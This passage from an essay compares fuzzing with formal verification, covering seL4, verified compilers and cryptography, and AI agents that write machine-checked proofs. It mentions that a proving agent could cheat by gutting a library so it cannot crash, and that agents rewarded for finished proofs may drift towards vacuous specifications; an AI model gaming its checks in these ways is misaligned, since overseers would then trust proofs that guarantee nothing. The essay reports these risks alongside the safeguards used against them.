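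Far more people use verified cryptography, mostly without knowing it. Firefox has included code from HACL*, a verified library, since 2017, and Chrome uses verified arithmetic from Fiat-Crypto. Cryptographic code suits verification well because it is short, rarely changes, and has a published standard to serve as a specification. In 2022, Nicky Mouha found an overflow in the standard code for SHA-3, a method of computing digital fingerprints. The bug had been there for more than a decade, but triggering it took an input of about four gigabytes, so ordinary fuzzing was unlikely to find it. This gave Python's developers good reason to replace that code with HACL*, which they did in Python 3.12.

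At seL4's rate, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 92,000 person-years. Much of the code is drivers that any one machine doesn't need, but even a hundredth of the kernel would be far more than people could verify by hand.

### What attackers and testers found

The longest search of a verified program is probably still the one in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The researchers built a tool, Csmith, that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether their outputs differed. Over three years, they found more than 325 bugs in ordinary compilers, many of them in the optimizers that rewrite a program to make it faster.

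Testing found no such bugs in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler, even after six years of processor time. It did find wrong translations in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. Another bug produced an instruction containing a number too large for its field. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor had left out the limit, so the proof did not rule out this error.

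A trial under DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) came closer to a real attack. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer around seL4 in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2015, a team of professional hackers started with the source code and full control of one compartment, which ran ordinary Linux, and had six weeks to break out. They didn't escape or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

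A proof covering 8,700 lines of code was enough to contain that copy of Linux, whose millions of lines had not been proved correct. This partly solves the problem of isolation layers that share a kernel, because the shared part has been proved correct. The engineers also redesigned the system and used safer languages elsewhere, so the proof was not the only reason the containment held. Six weeks of work by one team in 2015 is also a small budget compared with what a government could spend on AI agents today.

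In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or make it return wrong answers, but none were in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proof check.

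An AI search of verified code had a similar result. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), kirancodes described giving a Claude agent a weekend to attack lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million trials, and also wrote 48 attack files.

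It found no memory flaws in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the part that reads ZIP headers, which had no theorems about it, and an overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. When a program requests n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for bookkeeping. If n is close to the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps around, and the program gets about 23 bytes and then writes far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this overflow, which is almost the same as the volunteer's caption bug.

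The clean result for lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for proofs than it looks, because Lean is a memory-safe language and the code might have had no overflows even without proofs. The main theorem kirancodes quotes guarantees only that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for anything under a gigabyte. It doesn't cover files that no compressor produced, which are what an attacker would send. Separating the effect of the proofs from that of the language would require running the same agent on an unverified Lean program of similar size.

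No one appears to have published an AI search of seL4 on this scale. Such a search would help isolate the effect of the proofs, because seL4 is written in C and a memory-safe language couldn't explain a lack of bugs.

### Other ways for a proof to miss

Most of the bugs above were in unproved code next to the proved code. A proof can also fail to protect users when the specification is wrong, when the checker or the hardware doesn't behave as assumed, or when the attack exploits something the model leaves out.

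Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong specification in libcrux, Cryspen's verified cryptographic library. The library implements ML-KEM, a NIST post-quantum standard, but the specification for one module described a different function from the one in the standard. Attempting a proof should have exposed the mismatch between the specification and the code, but the developers had set the checker to accept that module's proofs without checking them. The project's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. The error dated from the first version of the specification, in August 2024. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, but others can check these claims in the library's files.

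The proof checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits found one in Lean that made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look valid (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A sensible defense is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, since a false proof would then have to pass all of them.

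Hardware causes subtler problems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) verifies xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the bytes of the compiled kernel. The verification turned up 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the widely used mathematical model of the RISC-V processor that the proof relied on. The proof also assumes that the processor keeps reads and writes to shared memory in a fairly strict order. RISC-V allows a looser order, and the proof doesn't apply to chips that use it. In 2018, the Meltdown attack showed that programs on many Intel processors could read memory that the hardware was supposed to protect. The developers of seL4 had to add a workaround, although nothing in the kernel's logic was wrong.

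Attackers can also learn secrets from how long a calculation takes. In 2024, the developers of curve25519-dalek, a popular cryptographic library, fixed a leak of this kind. They had written a subtraction to take the same time whatever the secret key was, but the compiler's optimization added a jump that the program took only for some values. The answers were still correct, so a proof of functional correctness would not have revealed the leak. HACL*'s developers do prove that their source code's timing doesn't depend on secrets, but that guarantee also relies on the compiler not introducing such a leak.

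Some attacks never touch the verified code. In 2024, a backdoor was found in liblzma, another compression library, after an attacker had spent years gaining the maintainer's trust. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports on proofs for parts of that library and notes that the attacker used the release and build files, so a proof of memory safety wouldn't have helped. Jonathan Spring, in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, adds design flaws to what proofs leave open. Software can do exactly what its developers intended and still be dangerous in a setting they didn't consider.

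These failures limit what "formally verified" means. Unlike the bugs that a fuzzer keeps finding, they are confined to a known set of assumptions, which is often much smaller than the program. Both the defender and an attacker with a huge budget can still search those assumptions for flaws.

### Proofs without the person-years

Labor was the main obstacle to verification until recently. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would remove it. Language models often make things up, but this does little harm in a proof, because the checker rejects every invalid step and the model can try again. A company can use the proof without trusting the model or reading what it wrote.

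Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for code in 123 open-source libraries, made with a company called Theorem. Every library already had at least one fuzz test, a small program that feeds it random input. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the system turns such a test into a theorem:

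1. It compiles the library and the test into one program, with extra checks that turn any bad memory access into a crash.
2. It combines the program with mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux system around it, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof for the checker Rocq. If the agent runs into a real bug, it fixes the library and starts again on the new version.

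An agent could cheat by changing the library until it did nothing and so couldn't crash. To discourage this, the system penalizes changes, rewards the agent for proving which inputs a change affects, and logs every change for audit.

The work produced proofs for 239 entry points, as the developers call these tests, and uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some took inputs of tens of megabytes to trigger, which fuzzers rarely try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that one was an overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML reader. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

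| System | Size of program | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line or instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line |
| CompCert, by hand | A small compiler | Eight times the compiler | 8 per line |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 lines, or 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 240 per line, 183 per instruction |
| Typical program in Anthropic's project | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

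The AI proofs are long partly because they work on machine code, where a single line of C can become several instructions, and partly because AI writes long-winded proofs. The wordiness hardly affects how far the proofs can be trusted, but it adds to the work of writing and checking them. The xv6 researchers still had to lay out the overall plan themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

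The guarantees from Anthropic's project are narrower than seL4's. They cover only inputs under 64 megabytes and programs that do one thing at a time. They apply to RISC-V builds with the extra checks included, while most people run ordinary builds on Intel-compatible or Arm processors. A good compiler should carry the result over, but that is another assumption. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program on an Intel-compatible processor. Anthropic has also published specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so 239 counts only the successes and is little guide to how often the method works.

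Mathematics provides more evidence that labor is no longer the bottleneck. Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, 65 times the length of seL4's proof. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long and has passed six checkers, but that nobody can yet explain why it works.

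Small projects can be cheap to verify. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) deleted the proofs from the verified version of curve25519-dalek and had coding agents write new ones. In one step, a model worked out and proved corrected versions of 11 properties for $45.

The cost of verifying a whole library can only be estimated roughly. If a line of proof takes 15 tokens and the model costs $25 per million output tokens, writing 600,000 lines once costs $225. Failed attempts and rereading might multiply that by 20, to $4,500. A small company could afford that, and perhaps so could a volunteer with a grant. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and Lim and colleagues list token cost among the things that must still come down before verification becomes routine.

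An attempted proof is useful even if nobody finishes it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite parts of Python's main interpreter in Lean, function by function. They tested each rewritten function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the agents proved anything about it. They have covered 16% of the interpreter so far and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying parts of its blockchain software exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked in review. If that is common, a defender could use proof attempts to find bugs that an attacker with the same model and an ordinary harness would miss.

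### Saying what the program should do

The main specification of seL4 took about 4,900 lines, while Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one. People had to decide what belonged in the specification, and a proof checker cannot determine whether they decided well.

Anthropic's project got around this by using the fuzz tests as specifications. Lim and colleagues show what that can miss, using a made-up library that reads data from a stream. The test opens the stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. The library wrongly limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of what is left. On the first read the two are the same, so the proof succeeds for every input. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, as any normal program might, gets 16 bytes from past the end of the stream.

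Lim and colleagues propose a test that turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of legal calls, such as open, read, read, close. A proof about that test would cover every program that uses the library properly. Deciding which calls are legal is difficult. If the test allows reading from a closed stream, it will crash even if the library has no bug, and if it forbids too much, it will hide real bugs. An AI workflow drafts the rules from the library's code and documentation, and people check them. Lim and colleagues have written such tests for 29 libraries and published them as a challenge, since they are harder to prove than the original tests. Their objection is sound, although they come from a fuzzing research group and their example isn't a real bug.

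Benchmarks suggest that AI has improved faster at proofs than at specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave models 189 small programming tasks that each required code, a specification and a proof. The best model in early 2025 wrote correct code for 61% of them and a good specification for 51%, but a successful proof for under 4%.

By autumn 2026, agents were proving properties of whole software libraries, but specifications were still unreliable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports several examples. Lean accepted 89.5% of one agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. On a test of describing real software, leading models scored almost 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. Asked to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines,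 Claude wrote a description that passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. It more or less reproduced the appendix of the academic paper that Etcd's method comes from.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if specifications need experts. But others have found the same problem. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) from OpenAI's mathematics papers didn't state the theorem the paper claimed, even though statements in mathematics are short and precise.

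Errors of this sort can be hard to spot. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus quote, a model had to formalize a deliberately wrong piece of school algebra, which states that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion follows from the impossible condition, and the checker accepts the proof. A specification for the photo library that covered only captions with a negative length would be just as easy to prove and just as useless. An agent rewarded for finished proofs may drift towards such statements without anyone asking for them.

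The usual remedy is to keep people in charge of the specification. In the liblzma project, agents write and repair the proofs, but a person must approve every change to the statements being proved. Another precaution is to avoid using a model to describe the code. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, use conventional tools to translate Rust code into Lean, so that an AI can make mistakes only in the proof, where the checker will catch them.

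General properties take the least human judgment to specify. "Never crashes" and "never reads outside its own memory" mean the same thing for every program, so nobody has to rewrite them for each one. They also cover the flaws that fuzzers find and that memory-safe languages prevent. Ruling out flaws in an application's own rules requires a specification written for that application. Before anyone can prove that a read-only user can't create an administrator's login token, somebody has to write down who may do what, and a clinic's appointment system probably has no such document.

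### Paying once or paying again

Unlike a search for bugs, a proof doesn't lose value as attackers spend more, but it does when the program changes. Klein and colleagues describe a new feature that affected less than 5% of seL4's code and took about a person-year to re-verify. Each proof in Anthropic's project applies to one compiled program, so every release needs a new proof, although an agent can presumably reuse most of the old one. Defenders control how often the program changes, but not how much attackers spend.

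Suppose a program yields 0.75 bugs per doubling, so the defender must outspend the attacker about tenfold to keep the attacker's expected bugs at 0.1. Suppose also that the attacker's total spending starts at $10,000 and doubles every year, and that a proof costs $300,000 plus $30,000 a year to keep up to date. The proof covers most of the program, but the rest still yields 0.15 bugs per doubling, so the defender has to search that part too.

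| Year | Attacker's total | Defender's total, search only | Defender's total, proof plus search of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $103,000 | $347,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $207,000 | $394,000 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $413,000 | $458,000 |
| 4 | $80,000 | $826,000 | $556,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $1.65 million | $722,000 |

The proof pays for itself in the fourth year, but the race continues because the defender still has to spend $1.70 on the unproved part for every dollar the attacker spends. If the proof covered nearly everything and left a yield of only 0.015, searching the rest would cost about $1,600 in the fifth year instead of $272,000. Removing the last few percent of the yield therefore matters more than removing the first half, but those last few percent are often in the parts that are hardest to specify.

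If a proof cost $4,500 instead of $300,000, the defender would save money from the first year, and the amount saved would depend almost entirely on how much of the program the proof covers.

Small defenders also benefit because a proof is much easier to check than to find. If a foundation pays for a proof about a shared library, anyone can run the checker on it. Publishing a proof doesn't point attackers to a flaw as a patch does, though they can use its list of assumptions to see where else to look. But the fixes for the hundreds of bugs that Claude found along the way are ordinary patches, with the usual delays.

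Size and stability make some software a much better candidate for verification. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor suggests starting with widely used programs that have under 200,000 lines and a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. Even a simple property needs automation at that size. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that progress on handwritten safety specifications for Rust's standard library levelled off around October 2025, with only a small fraction covered. A tool that generates the tests automatically then increased coverage about tenfold. Spring notes that verification is also easier when engineers write the program and its proof together, which favours new code over old.

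The photo library meets these conditions. It is small, thousands of programs use it, and its users mainly need to know that no photograph can make it read or write outside its own memory. The hospital's patient record system is large, changes every month and follows rules that differ between wards. For software like that, running it on a verified kernel, as in the helicopter, is more realistic than verifying the software itself, but somebody would first have to move the system onto such a kernel.
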